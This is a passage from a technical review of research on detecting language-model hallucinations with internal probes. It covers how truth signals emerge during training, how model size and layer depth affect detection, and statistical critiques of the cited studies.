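So the vector is shorter after a true statement. A linear probe cannot use this difference in length directly, but the next step, layer normalisation, makes it detectable by rescaling every vector to the same length. For example, if all four coefficients are 1 and the residual stream also contains one fixed component of length 1, then after a wrong attribute ζ has a squared length of 4 and the total length is √5. Rescaling to length 1 shrinks the fixed component to 0.45. After a correct attribute, ζ is zero and the fixed component stays at 1, so a linear probe can separate the two cases with a cut-off between 0.45 and 1. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation, no linear probe can separate them at the token y in this model. The rescaling also sharpens the prediction of y′ after a true statement, which is how the model lowers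 its loss.

### Memorisation comes first

In a second version, training adjusted everything, including how the attention layer weights the tokens. With 512 subjects, vectors of 256 numbers and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 examples. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute after a wrong first one.

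A model can't recognise a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one, so this order is unsurprising. The rewards also differ greatly. Memorising the facts cuts the loss on the second attribute from 9 bits to about 0.17, a gain roughly a hundred times larger than the 0.08 bits from tracking truth. When false examples were rarer, the signal took longer to appear, but it still formed when only one example in a thousand was false. It never formed when every example was true. (In the simpler version with fixed attention, it did form even then.)

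Model size mattered too. The grid below shows the probe's AUROC at x′, the last token before the second attribute, after training with ρ = 0.99.

| Facts to memorise | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Models with 32-number vectors carried no signal, but models with 64-number vectors did. It isn't clear whether the narrowest models failed to memorise the facts or memorised them without learning to track truth. The signal improved up to a width of 128 and then weakened slightly, and having more facts to store lowered the AUROC at every width that carried a signal. A minimum size is therefore possible in principle, but these results don't support any particular threshold for real language models, because even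 GPT-2 Small, with its 768-number vectors, is far wider than any model in the grid.

### The same process in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers on real factual sentences, in pairs that were either both true or both false. Memorisation again came before the truth signal. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on artificial tokens, but they had again built the pairing into the data.

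One experiment tested whether false statements affect later predictions in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The prompts contained sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this drop, but the experiment doesn't show how the model came to behave this way. The model may just be continuing a pattern of wrong answers in the prompt.

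In the most direct check, Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. At each checkpoint, they measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a probe classified the surrounding statements as true or false, and how much more spread out the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones (the entropy gap).

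| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 | 0.217 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 | 0.421 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 | 0.479 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a more gradual version of the two phases in these figures, though the resemblance is faint. By step 20,000, memorisation had reached 75% of its final level, and the probe had covered 77% of the distance from 0.5 to its final AUROC. At step 3,000, the two shares were 28% and 26%. The signal and memorisation grew almost together, without the long delay seen in the one-layer model. The researchers suggest that this is because a real model is exposed to new facts throughout training. This is plausible, since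 each fact could go through its own two phases at a different time. An untrained model's AUROC was 0.383 rather than 0.5, which suggests that individual values may be off by about 0.1.

They found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. So the one-layer model shows that next-token training can produce a truth signal, but real models probably produce theirs in another way, or in several ways.

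### Predicting failed recall during training

The signal in these experiments concerns statements the model reads, not its own answers. In the one-layer model, an attribute counts as wrong when it differs from the one the model has memorised. If the model has memorised the wrong fact and then produces it, there is no difference to detect.

Tamoyan and colleagues tracked how a signal more closely related to hallucination develops during training, using the known and forgotten facts described in the previous section. They probed Pythia-1.4B every 5,000 steps from 0 to 143,000. In the untrained model, the probe did no better than the baseline. Its accuracy on the facts used to train the probe then rose quickly and levelled off early, while its accuracy on test facts improved more gradually. The probe did best in the middle layers on its training facts and in the upper layers on the test facts.

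They conclude that the signal appears early in training, saturates quickly and peaks in intermediate layers. At these checkpoints, the last two claims fit the training facts better than the test facts. Only the test facts measure what the probe has learned beyond memorised examples, so their slower rise is the better estimate of how the signal develops. That rise is also small, since the fully trained model's probe beat the baseline by only about three percentage points.

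Accuracy is hard to compare between checkpoints because the labels depend on the model. An untrained network ranks tokens roughly at random, and the top 500 tokens are only about 1% of Pythia's vocabulary. If Tamoyan and colleagues relabelled the facts at every checkpoint, about 97% of the labelled facts would have counted as forgotten at the start, and the baseline would have fallen as the model learned. If they used the final model's labels at every checkpoint, the early probes were predicting what the model would know later, and could partly do so from how famous each film or footballer was.

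### Models trained on known facts

Researchers who compare the errors of small and large models usually don't know what was in the training text, so they can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from a fact the model never saw, one it saw and forgot, or an error in the text. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed this uncertainty by training their own models at Google DeepMind. The work is two years old and its models are small, but it is still the most controlled test of how size affects the detection of hallucinations.

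The researchers trained the models on facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, predicate and object. The five model sizes were 3.15 million, 25.2 million, 113 million, 403 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. One dataset held 1% of the graph (over 6.5 million facts), and another held 10%. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data. The researchers then gave each model a subject and a predicate, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the object it gave matched none of those listed for that pair.

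For a fixed set of facts, larger models hallucinated less, and so did models that made more passes over the data. Models of the same size hallucinated more when they had more facts to learn. On the smaller dataset, the largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong, and reaching that error rate took a model about ten times larger than the size then considered optimal for that amount of data. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts it had never seen.

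Hron and colleagues trained separate detectors for each language model. Some took the complete triplet, including the model's answer, and classified whether the answer was wrong. Others took the vector of a single answer token and were trained to find the first wrong token. Each kind had a "head" version, which left the language model frozen and trained only a new output layer, much like a probe, and a "full" version, which retrained the entire model. The training examples came from five answers sampled for each subject-predicate pair.

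Full detectors beat head detectors. Detection accuracy also rose with the size of the language model, but mainly because larger models made fewer errors. Hron and colleagues therefore relied on AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. But AUC-PR was lower for larger and longer-trained models, even though the full detector was as large as the model it judged. The researchers conclude that the hallucinations of larger models are harder to detect.

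### A problem with the measure

AUC-PR depends on how often the model hallucinates, although Hron and colleagues write that they prefer it because it doesn't. A detector that flags answers at random has a precision equal to the hallucination rate, so its AUC-PR is about 0.5 when half the answers are wrong and about 0.05 when 5% are. The hallucination rate also affects the AUC-PR of better detectors. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 for every model, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUC-PR is about 0.90 when half the answers are wrong but only 0.46 when 5% are.

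The largest models in the study had the lowest hallucination rates, so their AUC-PR would have fallen even if a random wrong answer was as easy to tell from a random right one as in the smaller models. The published trend therefore doesn't show whether the drop comes only from the lower rates or also from a real change in the errors. Reporting each model's AUROC would have helped, as would testing every detector on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

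The result still matters in practice because someone has to check the detector's alarms. If errors are rare, most of those alarms may be false even when the detector ranks answers well. This happens because errors are rare, and the same problem can affect detectors of other rare events.

The detection results also call for caution because the models generated their answers by sampling each token at random in proportion to its probability. When Hron and colleagues instead took the most probable token each time, the best model's hallucination rate fell from about 5% to about 1.5%. Random sampling therefore probably caused around 70% of that model's original errors. Such errors differ from the persistent, confident ones people usually mean when they say a large model's mistakes are hard to spot.

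### Easy errors disappear first

There is nevertheless good reason to expect that errors really do get harder to detect as models improve. Some wrong answers are guesses about unfamiliar subjects. Others are mix-ups, in which the model confidently recalls the wrong fact and its internal state may look much as it does during correct recall. If extra size mostly removes guesses, mix-ups will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

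The overall AUROC is an average over the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each is. If s is the share of wrong answers that are guesses,

AUROC = s × (AUROC for guesses) + (1 − s) × (AUROC for mix-ups)

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the effect. Three models answer the same 1,000 questions.

| Model | Guesses | Mix-ups | AUROC for guesses | AUROC for mix-ups | Overall AUROC |
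|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 800 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Medium | 500 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Large | 70 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The tiny model is below the minimum size, so it has no signal. The large model has a clearer signal than the medium one for both kinds of error, but its overall AUROC is lower because more than half of its errors are mix-ups.

This outcome depends on the numbers chosen. If the large model's AUROC for mix-ups were 0.80 instead of 0.70, its overall AUROC would be 0.87, and detection would seem to improve steadily with size. The large model also answers 750 more questions correctly than the tiny one, and a probe may give high risk scores to facts the model barely recalls, which would lower the AUROC further. The effect also assumes a fixed set of questions, since harder ones would make the large model guess again.

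*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests for code that they could not properly fulfil. When the task was impossible according to computing theory, the hallucination rate fell from 0.84 for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 0.32 for those of 80 billion or more. On these coding requests, size helped much less when the prompt included a plausible name for software that nobody had ever published. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differ mainly in size, and on plausible names the smaller had a rate of 0.79 and the larger 0.80.

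The other study, *The Detectability Gap* (Pranav Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026), compares how easy different errors are to detect. Darshan and colleagues put each question three times to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They divided the hallucinations into those where the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer and those where its answers varied. A detector based on how much the wording varied scored 0.13 to 0.29 higher in AUROC on the varying errors. This result is partly circular because variation also defined the groups, although Darshan and colleagues measured the variation in wording over whole responses to reduce the overlap.

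Their cleaner test used LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models, which fill in the tokens of an answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector tracked the model's confidence during one of the three answers, without access to the other two. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in LLaDA, by 0.09 to 0.12. Dream showed a gap in the same direction, but it was statistically significant on only one of three datasets. Repeated errors made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations in the Qwen model and only 16% to 30% in Dream, so their share varies between models of similar size. Darshan and colleagues didn't compare different sizes of the same model, so their results don't show whether repeated errors become more common as models grow.

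### Later comparisons of size

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Hron and colleagues' experiment with controlled training data. Several have compared detectors on existing models of different sizes, without finding that detection gets steadily worse as models grow.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports the widest range of scores for detecting models' own errors. Its models work through reasoning problems in writing, a different task from recalling a fact. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.669 at 7 billion parameters, 0.762 at 14 billion and 0.977 at 72 billion. The paper attributes the dip to differences in training. The largest model had the highest score, so these results don't fit a simple inverse relation between size and detectability.

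The evidence from factual questions is weaker. *ICR Probe* (2025) describes its signals as "largely scale-invariant" after tests on Qwen2.5 with 3 and 14 billion parameters. It bases this on its lead over Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which was 3.8 points at the smaller size and 3.9 at the larger. But the lead would also stay constant if both detectors improved or worsened by the same amount, so it doesn't show that errors were equally detectable at both sizes.

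*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tests a detector that checks text for inconsistent facts on three sizes of Phi-3, a family of Microsoft models. It finds similar AUC-PR values at 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the values on three question sets were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.63. Random flagging would have scored about the same as the hallucination rates, which were 65%, 69% and 49%, so the detector was barely better than chance on the first two sets. The hallucination rate also didn't fall steadily with size, so the larger models probably didn't eliminate many easy errors.

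When models read supplied answers, they all see the same errors, so selection doesn't affect the comparison. Lee and colleagues found their steady rise with size using such answers. But in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, where separate models judged fixed text, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters within the Qwen family added only one percentage point, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. Larger models may well represent truth more clearly, but the gain can be small.

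A better test would ask several sizes of one model family the same questions, sample a few answers to each, and report the AUROC separately for repeated and varying errors. If the selection account is right, the share of repeated errors should rise with size while the AUROC within each group stays level or improves. If the AUROC for repeated errors also fell, larger models' mistakes would themselves be harder to detect, and Hron and colleagues' conclusion would hold beyond the measure they chose.

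## Which layers hold the signal

A probe usually takes its input from a single layer, so comparing models of different sizes requires deciding which layers correspond. Layer 12 is the last layer of GPT-2 Small but only a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL. Researchers usually give relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Some count the input vectors as layer 0, while others start with the first layer's output. In a 12-layer model, a difference of one layer changes the relative depth by eight or nine percentage points.

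Thin evidence supports three rival claims about how the best depth for detecting hallucinations changes with model size. One is that it increases as models grow, another is that it stays near 50%, and the third is that the signal is concentrated in a few layers at some sizes and spread across many at others.

### How a model is thought to recall a fact

Besides attention, each layer has an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) summarises earlier work on how attention and MLPs recall a fact. In the prompt "The director of the movie Inception is", the MLPs in the early layers add stored information about the film to the vector for "Inception". Information about the relation, here "director", then spreads through the prompt. In the late layers, attention copies the director's name to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Experiments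 on GPT-2 also found that the MLPs in the middle layers were especially important for recall.

On this account, a probe at the last prompt token should find little in the early layers, because that token's vector contains hardly any information about the film yet. But the account may not fit every model. Gao tested Pythia-1.4B by adding noise to the input and restoring one component at a time. For all eight prompts, restoring the first layer's MLP did the most to bring back the answer.

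### The best layer in each model

Roy and colleagues looked for the best layer at position zero in each of their seven models.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, counting from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 1 | 9% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 5 | 45% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 11 | 47% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 28 | 59% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 85% |

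The first version of their paper concludes that the best depth increases systematically with size in the Pythia family. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the best depths are 45%, 0%, 47% and 25%, and their rank correlation with size is zero. Across all seven models the correlation is 0.64, but with so few models it would need to be about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Without Qwen2.5-7B, the only instruct model, it falls to 0.43. The revised version claims only that the best depth varies with size and architecture.

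The 0% result for Pythia-410M is probably an artefact, a possibility Roy and colleagues raise themselves. They describe layer 0 as the embedding layer, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is. Pythia encodes word order later, inside attention. If every prompt ended in the same token, such as a question mark, the vector at position zero would be identical for every question and no probe could do better than chance.

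So either the prompts ended in different tokens, or "layer 0" is the first layer's output, after attention has mixed in some of the question. Either way, the probe was probably picking up the wording of the prompt. The 20 items about people's lives were sentences to complete, so they may well have ended in different tokens from the trivia questions, and Pythia-410M got far more of them right.

Tamoyan and colleagues measured probe accuracy at each layer on their known and forgotten facts. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, accuracy levelled off at around 0.82 from about the fifth layer, then dipped slightly in the last three. In Pythia-12B, accuracy rose slowly through the network. They conclude that Pythia needs more layers to make the same information available. However, they trained each probe for only three passes through the data and gave each layer a slightly different learning rate,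 so some of the slow rise could come from probes that had not finished training.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many simpler features, to find features that separated known from forgotten facts in all four of their categories. In Gemma 2 2B, these general features were mainly in the middle and final layers. The early plateau may therefore depend partly on cues that work for only one type of entity.

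Both studies tested Pythia-1.4B. Roy and colleagues found that its best layer was just before the halfway point, while Tamoyan and colleagues got their highest test accuracy in the upper layers. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the task and the labels as well as the model.

### Why the best layer is an unstable statistic

When several layers score almost the same, noise determines which one scores highest. Suppose 12 neighbouring layers of a 24-layer model are equally good, and each is equally likely to score highest. The reported depth of the best layer could vary by up to 48 percentage points, and two experiments with different questions would differ by about 17 points on average.

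The best layer also depends on how researchers measure the signal. Gao measured the distance between the average activations for correct and hallucinated answers. In Pythia-1.4B, this distance was greatest in the last five layers, far from the layer where Roy and colleagues' probe did best. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as each layer adds to them, so the distance between the two averages can grow even if the two sets of activations overlap as much as before.

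Reporting a range of good layers would be more informative than reporting only the best one. Researchers could also resample the questions many times and report how often each layer came first. If one layer came first in 90% of the resamples, its depth would be unlikely to be an accident of which questions were used.

### Is the signal always halfway through?

Yocam and colleagues argue that the signal peaks at 46–53% of a model's depth, whatever the model's size, and call this a "scale-invariant architectural property". They tested three models, the largest with 49 times as many parameters as the smallest. As before, the models read supplied answers to TruthfulQA questions. The last column below gives the depths at which the AUROC was within 0.03 of its peak. With only 150 test examples, chance could produce a gap that large between equally good layers.

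| Model | Peak layer | Peak depth | Peak AUROC | Depths within 0.03 of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 6 of 12 | 50% | 0.754 | 33–75% |
| Phi-3-mini | 17 of 32 | 53% | 0.888 | 47–72% |
| LLaMA 3-8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | 0.898 | 41–66% |

The peaks are close together, but the good layers cover much wider ranges. These results fit a best depth that stays at 50% as models grow, or one that moves from 40% to 60%. The three models also come from different families, so differences in training could hide a change with size.

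Another of the paper's measures varies more across the models. The gap between the probe's average scores for wrong and right answers is largest at 75% depth in OPT-125M (layer 9), compared with 50% in Phi-3-mini and 47% in LLaMA 3-8B. The layer curves support a looser claim, that in all three models the AUROC is at or below chance at the input, rises quickly over the first third of the layers, and declines after the middle. The decline is steep in OPT-125M, where the AUROC falls to 0.585 at the last layer, but mild in the two larger models, where it stays above 0.83.

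### Concentrated or spread out

The third claim comes from a study of AI agents, which act by writing commands, called tool calls, that other software carries out. A model hallucinates a tool call when, for example, it names a function that doesn't exist. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026) compares detectors on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. One detector uses measurements of attention from each layer. At 3 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.957, just above the 0.947 reached by a probe on the hidden states. At 8 billion, a detector that combines information along the whole path through the layers scored highest, at 0.888. At 14 billion, the layer-by-layer detector was ahead again, by 0.917 to 0.882.

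The study's explanation is that the signal spreads across 32 layers in the 8-billion-parameter model and becomes concentrated again at 14 billion. This is possible, but comparing detectors gives only indirect evidence about layers. A detector that combines layers could perform better because it averages out noise or because its features suit that particular model. A rise and fall across three sizes could also reflect differences between model families. A wrong function name also differs from a wrong fact, since the prompt usually lists the available functions.

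Roy and colleagues tested more directly whether the signal is concentrated in specific layers by giving one probe the vectors from every layer at once. This raised the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.008, while averaging the vectors lowered it by 0.012 to 0.021. In the first version of their paper, they conclude that the signal is concentrated. But the small gain is equally consistent with most layers holding the same information, because a probe that already had one layer's vector would then gain little from the others. Averaging could do worse because it mixes vectors that represent that information differently.

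### When the answer itself can be read off

A probe can pick up that recall is likely to fail without showing what the model will say. To find where the answer itself appears, researchers often use the logit lens. It takes the conversion that normally turns the final vector into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer:

scores at layer L = W_U · LN(h_L)

Here h_L is the residual stream at layer L, LN is the model's final normalisation step, and W_U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If "Paris" ranks fourth at layer 20, it would have been the model's fourth choice had the model stopped at that layer.

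Gao applied the lens to 817 TruthfulQA questions and recorded the earliest layer at which the first token of the correct answer ranked in the top ten. If the token never ranked that high at an intermediate layer, Gao counted the answer as appearing at the final layer.

| Model | Layers | Average depth at which the answer appears | Answers not in the top ten at any intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
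| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 97.7% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 97.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 95.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 82.3% | 27.1% |

Gao gives the overall range as 26.8% to 93.4%, though the figures for Mistral and Llama vary slightly between parts of the paper. The paper covers models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but these rates come only from base models with about 7 billion or more, so they don't show how small models compare. Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the end of the network.

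The last column is hard to interpret, mainly because it combines two outcomes. Some correct answers may reach the top ten at the final layer, while others may never reach the top ten because the model hasn't learned them. In the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models at 7 or 8 billion parameters selected the correct answer on only 19–22% of questions. Many TruthfulQA answers are also whole sentences, so the first token may be "The" or "No", which gives little evidence of when the model retrieves a fact.

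In a control experiment in the same paper, models labeled reviews as positive or negative. The correct label appeared late in only 0.5% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0% for Mistral, which Gao takes as evidence that late appearance is specific to facts. But the rate was 100% for Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B, which Gao leaves out of the comparison because they can't do the task without examples. If failing at the task produces those rates, not knowing a fact should also inflate the rate on TruthfulQA.

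The logit lens may miss information, because an intermediate layer can represent an answer in a form that the final conversion doesn't decode. Gao therefore tried a tuned lens, which trains a separate correction for each layer. Its late rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 85.7%, almost the same as the logit lens's 85.9%. But the two lenses gave the same layer for only 74.9% of questions, and about 0.859 × 0.857 = 73.6% would be late under both lenses if the two results were independent. The average layer was 27.3 for the logit lens and 25.1 for the tuned lens. Among answers that appeared before the final layer, the averages work out to about layer 23 and layer 8. The tuned lens therefore does little to confirm which answers appear late, or how late the others appear.

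A small follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found an average depth of 91.0% and a late rate of 37.3%, compared with 85.9% for the base model. Instruction tuning may make the answer appear in earlier layers. Or it may just make the model more likely to start its reply with the answer, which would raise the rank of the right token even if recall happened at the same depth.

### Which layers contribute to the answer

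Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, looked for the layers that do most to produce a factual answer. They switched off the MLPs in a block of neighbouring layers and measured how much less probable the correct answer became:

Δ(w) = log P(a) − log P_w(a)

P(a) is the normal probability of the answer and P_w(a) is its probability with block w switched off. A Δ of 2 means the probability fell by a factor of about 7.4. Switching off layers 12–18 caused the largest drop in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though the effect in Qwen was spread over more of the network. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the largest drop came from switching off layers 20–26.

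This is stronger evidence about how the model works than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the computation. But switching off the MLPs in seven layers is a drastic change and could damage the model in ways unrelated to recall. Ryu and colleagues found that it barely affected function words such as "the", which makes general damage a less likely explanation, although such words are also easier to predict.

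These layers also help produce errors, so a layer can be important for making factual claims without favouring true claims over false ones. When the team measured the same drop for the tokens a model actually generated, large drops were more common for hallucinated tokens than for correct ones.

### What holds across model families

The table below lists the depths for four groups of models. Yocam and colleagues used LLaMA 3 and the others used Llama 3.1, and the questions also differed.

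| Model | Correctness easiest to predict | MLPs with most effect, from Ryu and colleagues | Average depth at which answer appears, from Gao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85%, from Roy and colleagues | 43–64% | 97.5% base, 91.0% instruct |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B | 47%, from Yocam and colleagues | 38–56% | 91.9% |
| Mistral-7B | no figure | 63–81% | 82.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25%, from Roy and colleagues | no figure | 96.2% |

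In the three models with both figures, correctness is easiest to predict at an earlier layer than the one where the answer appears under the logit lens. This order makes sense if a model gathers the information it needs before selecting a word, but the figures for where the answer appears are probably too high because they include cases where it never does. The depth at which MLPs matter most doesn't predict where the answer appears, since Mistral has the latest block of influential MLPs but the earliest answers.

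The best depth varies across model families, with no convincing trend by size. The most common pattern is a rise through the early layers followed by a broad plateau that includes the middle of the network. OPT-125M, Phi-3-mini, LLaMA 3-8B and Gemma 2 2B all fit it, although Gemma's plateau starts sooner. Pythia-12B keeps improving into deeper layers, and Qwen2.5-7B peaks near the end. GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B are the clearest exceptions because they peak early, but those peaks come from the noisiest comparison.

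The exact layer may not matter much when a probe judges supplied answers. Using the layer halfway through the network would have lowered the AUROC of Yocam and colleagues' probes by less than 0.01 in each model. A probe that has to predict the model's own mistakes may need a later layer, as the Qwen result suggests, so searching the whole network would be safer than relying on the midpoint.

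## When the signal appears as the answer is generated

Researchers can run a probe before the answer, partway through it or after it. A warning is most useful before the first token appears, because the system can still look the answer up, pass the question to a larger model or decline to reply. Roy and colleagues conclude that models above about one billion parameters show their strongest signal at this point, which they call position zero. Their data give this claim little support, although larger studies confirm that probes can find a useful signal there.

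### Position zero and position four

Roy and colleagues tested whether their probes scored differently at position zero and position four. A negative difference in the table means the probe did better before the answer began.

| Model | AUROC at position zero | AUROC at position four | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | +0.013 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | +0.070 | 0.596 |
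| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | +0.015 | 0.680 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | −0.083 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | −0.066 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | +0.001 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | −0.029 | 0.038 |

Three of the four models above one billion parameters did better at position zero, and the fourth, Pythia-6.9B, was flat. The three smaller models did slightly better at position four, but noise could easily explain those differences.

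These figures can't show where the signal peaks, because the test leaves out positions one to three. Each model's best AUROC is also higher than both of its scores in the table. The best probe may have come from one of the middle positions or from a different layer, as seems to have happened with GPT-2 Small.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

Each p-value comes from a paired t-test on five AUROC differences, one from each round of training and testing. The test assumes that these differences are independent, but any two rounds share three-quarters of their training questions. The differences therefore tend to vary less than they would across five separate experiments, which makes the p-values too small.

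A standard correction allows for the overlap. If d is the average difference and s² is the variance of the five differences, then

usual t = d / √(s² × 1/5)

corrected t = d / √(s² × (1/5 + 1/4))

The added 1/4 is the ratio of test questions to training questions. The correction divides every t by 1.5. For Pythia-1.4B, t falls from about 4.4 to 2.9 and the p-value rises from 0.012 to about 0.044. The p-value rises from 0.038 to about 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.054 to about 0.15 for GPT-2 XL.

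Running seven tests also raises the chance of a false positive. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, or about 0.007, then the next smallest with 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. The smallest original p-value is 0.012, so the first comparison fails and none of the seven results is significant. Roy and colleagues mistakenly state that Pythia-1.4B survives the correction.

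They also argue that they don't need a correction because the seven models represent distinct phenomena. But they use the seven results to support a single claim about larger models, and a chance result in any of the larger ones would have counted as evidence for it.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B depends on an unusually small spread between rounds. A p-value of 0.038 for a difference of 0.029 implies that the five differences had a standard deviation of about 0.02. Each round tested only about 110 questions, and a single AUROC from that many has a standard error of about 0.05. For the differences to vary so little, the scores at the two positions would need a correlation above 0.9 across rounds. That could happen if the activations are very similar, but with only five rounds, the small spread could also be luck.

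A decline in the signal is plausible in some of these models, but the study doesn't establish one in any particular model. If there were no real differences and the seven tests were independent, two or more p-values would be 0.038 or lower only about 3% of the time. The true chance is higher because the p-values are too small.

### Output confidence and the value of an early warning

Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with output confidence, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens and adjusting for length.

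| Model | Best probe | Output confidence | Confidence's lead over the best probe | Confidence's lead over the probe at position zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.677 | 0.645 | −0.032 | +0.026 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | −0.008 | +0.094 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | +0.043 | +0.080 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | +0.023 | +0.086 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.705 | 0.730 | +0.025 | +0.072 |
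| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | +0.101 | +0.158 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | +0.081 | +0.122 |

Confidence beat the best probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, although Roy and colleagues write that it did so in six. The leads of 0.023 to 0.043 could be noise. The leads in the two largest models are between 2.5 and slightly over 3 standard errors, even if we cautiously assume that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. The comparison also favours the probe, because Roy and colleagues picked the best of many probes but calculated only one confidence score. Confidence beat the position-zero probe in every model.

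The paper's text gives confidence's lead for Pythia-6.9B as 0.157, but its table gives 0.101. The larger figure may be confidence's lead over the single-position probe at position four, which is exactly 0.157. For Qwen2.5-7B, the text gives 0.087 and the table gives 0.081, and no similar explanation fits.

Output confidence usually detects errors better than probes do, so Roy and colleagues argue for probes on the basis of timing. A probe can run at position zero, but output confidence, as they define it, requires the completed answer. They suggest medical and legal assistants as possible uses.

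But a simpler confidence score, the first token's probability, is also available at that point, because the model calculates it before emitting the token. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this score on 3,000 short factual questions with Qwen3.5-9B Instruct. The first token's probability had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.806 for the average over the whole answer. For a model that answers directly, it may therefore give as early a warning as a probe, without any training. Roy and colleagues didn't include this score in their comparison. A probe has a clearer advantage when the first token isn't part of the answer.

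### The step at which the answer is decided

A model asked for the capital of France might write "The capital of France is Paris." Most of these tokens would be the same whichever city it named. Yeom and colleagues call the step that produces "Paris" the commitment step.

To see what the model favours at each step, they define concept mass:

P_mass(t; c) = Σ P(v | question, tokens before step t), summed over every v in S_c

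Here c is an answer and S_c is the set of tokens that could begin any accepted form of it. If the answer is St Basil's Cathedral, the sum includes the probabilities of "Saint" and "St". The set typically contains 12 to 20 tokens, because it covers alternative names, capital letters and leading spaces. Calculating the concept mass of the correct answer requires knowing that answer, so this measure is a research tool and can't serve as a detector.

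Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B Instruct and aligned them at the commitment step, which they had located by hand. They kept only answers that clearly referred to a single concept. Two or more steps before the commitment step, the concept mass of the correct answer predicted correctness no better than chance. Its AUROC peaked at the commitment step and returned to chance within a few steps. The AUROC for the probability of the written token showed no such peak and stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 throughout.

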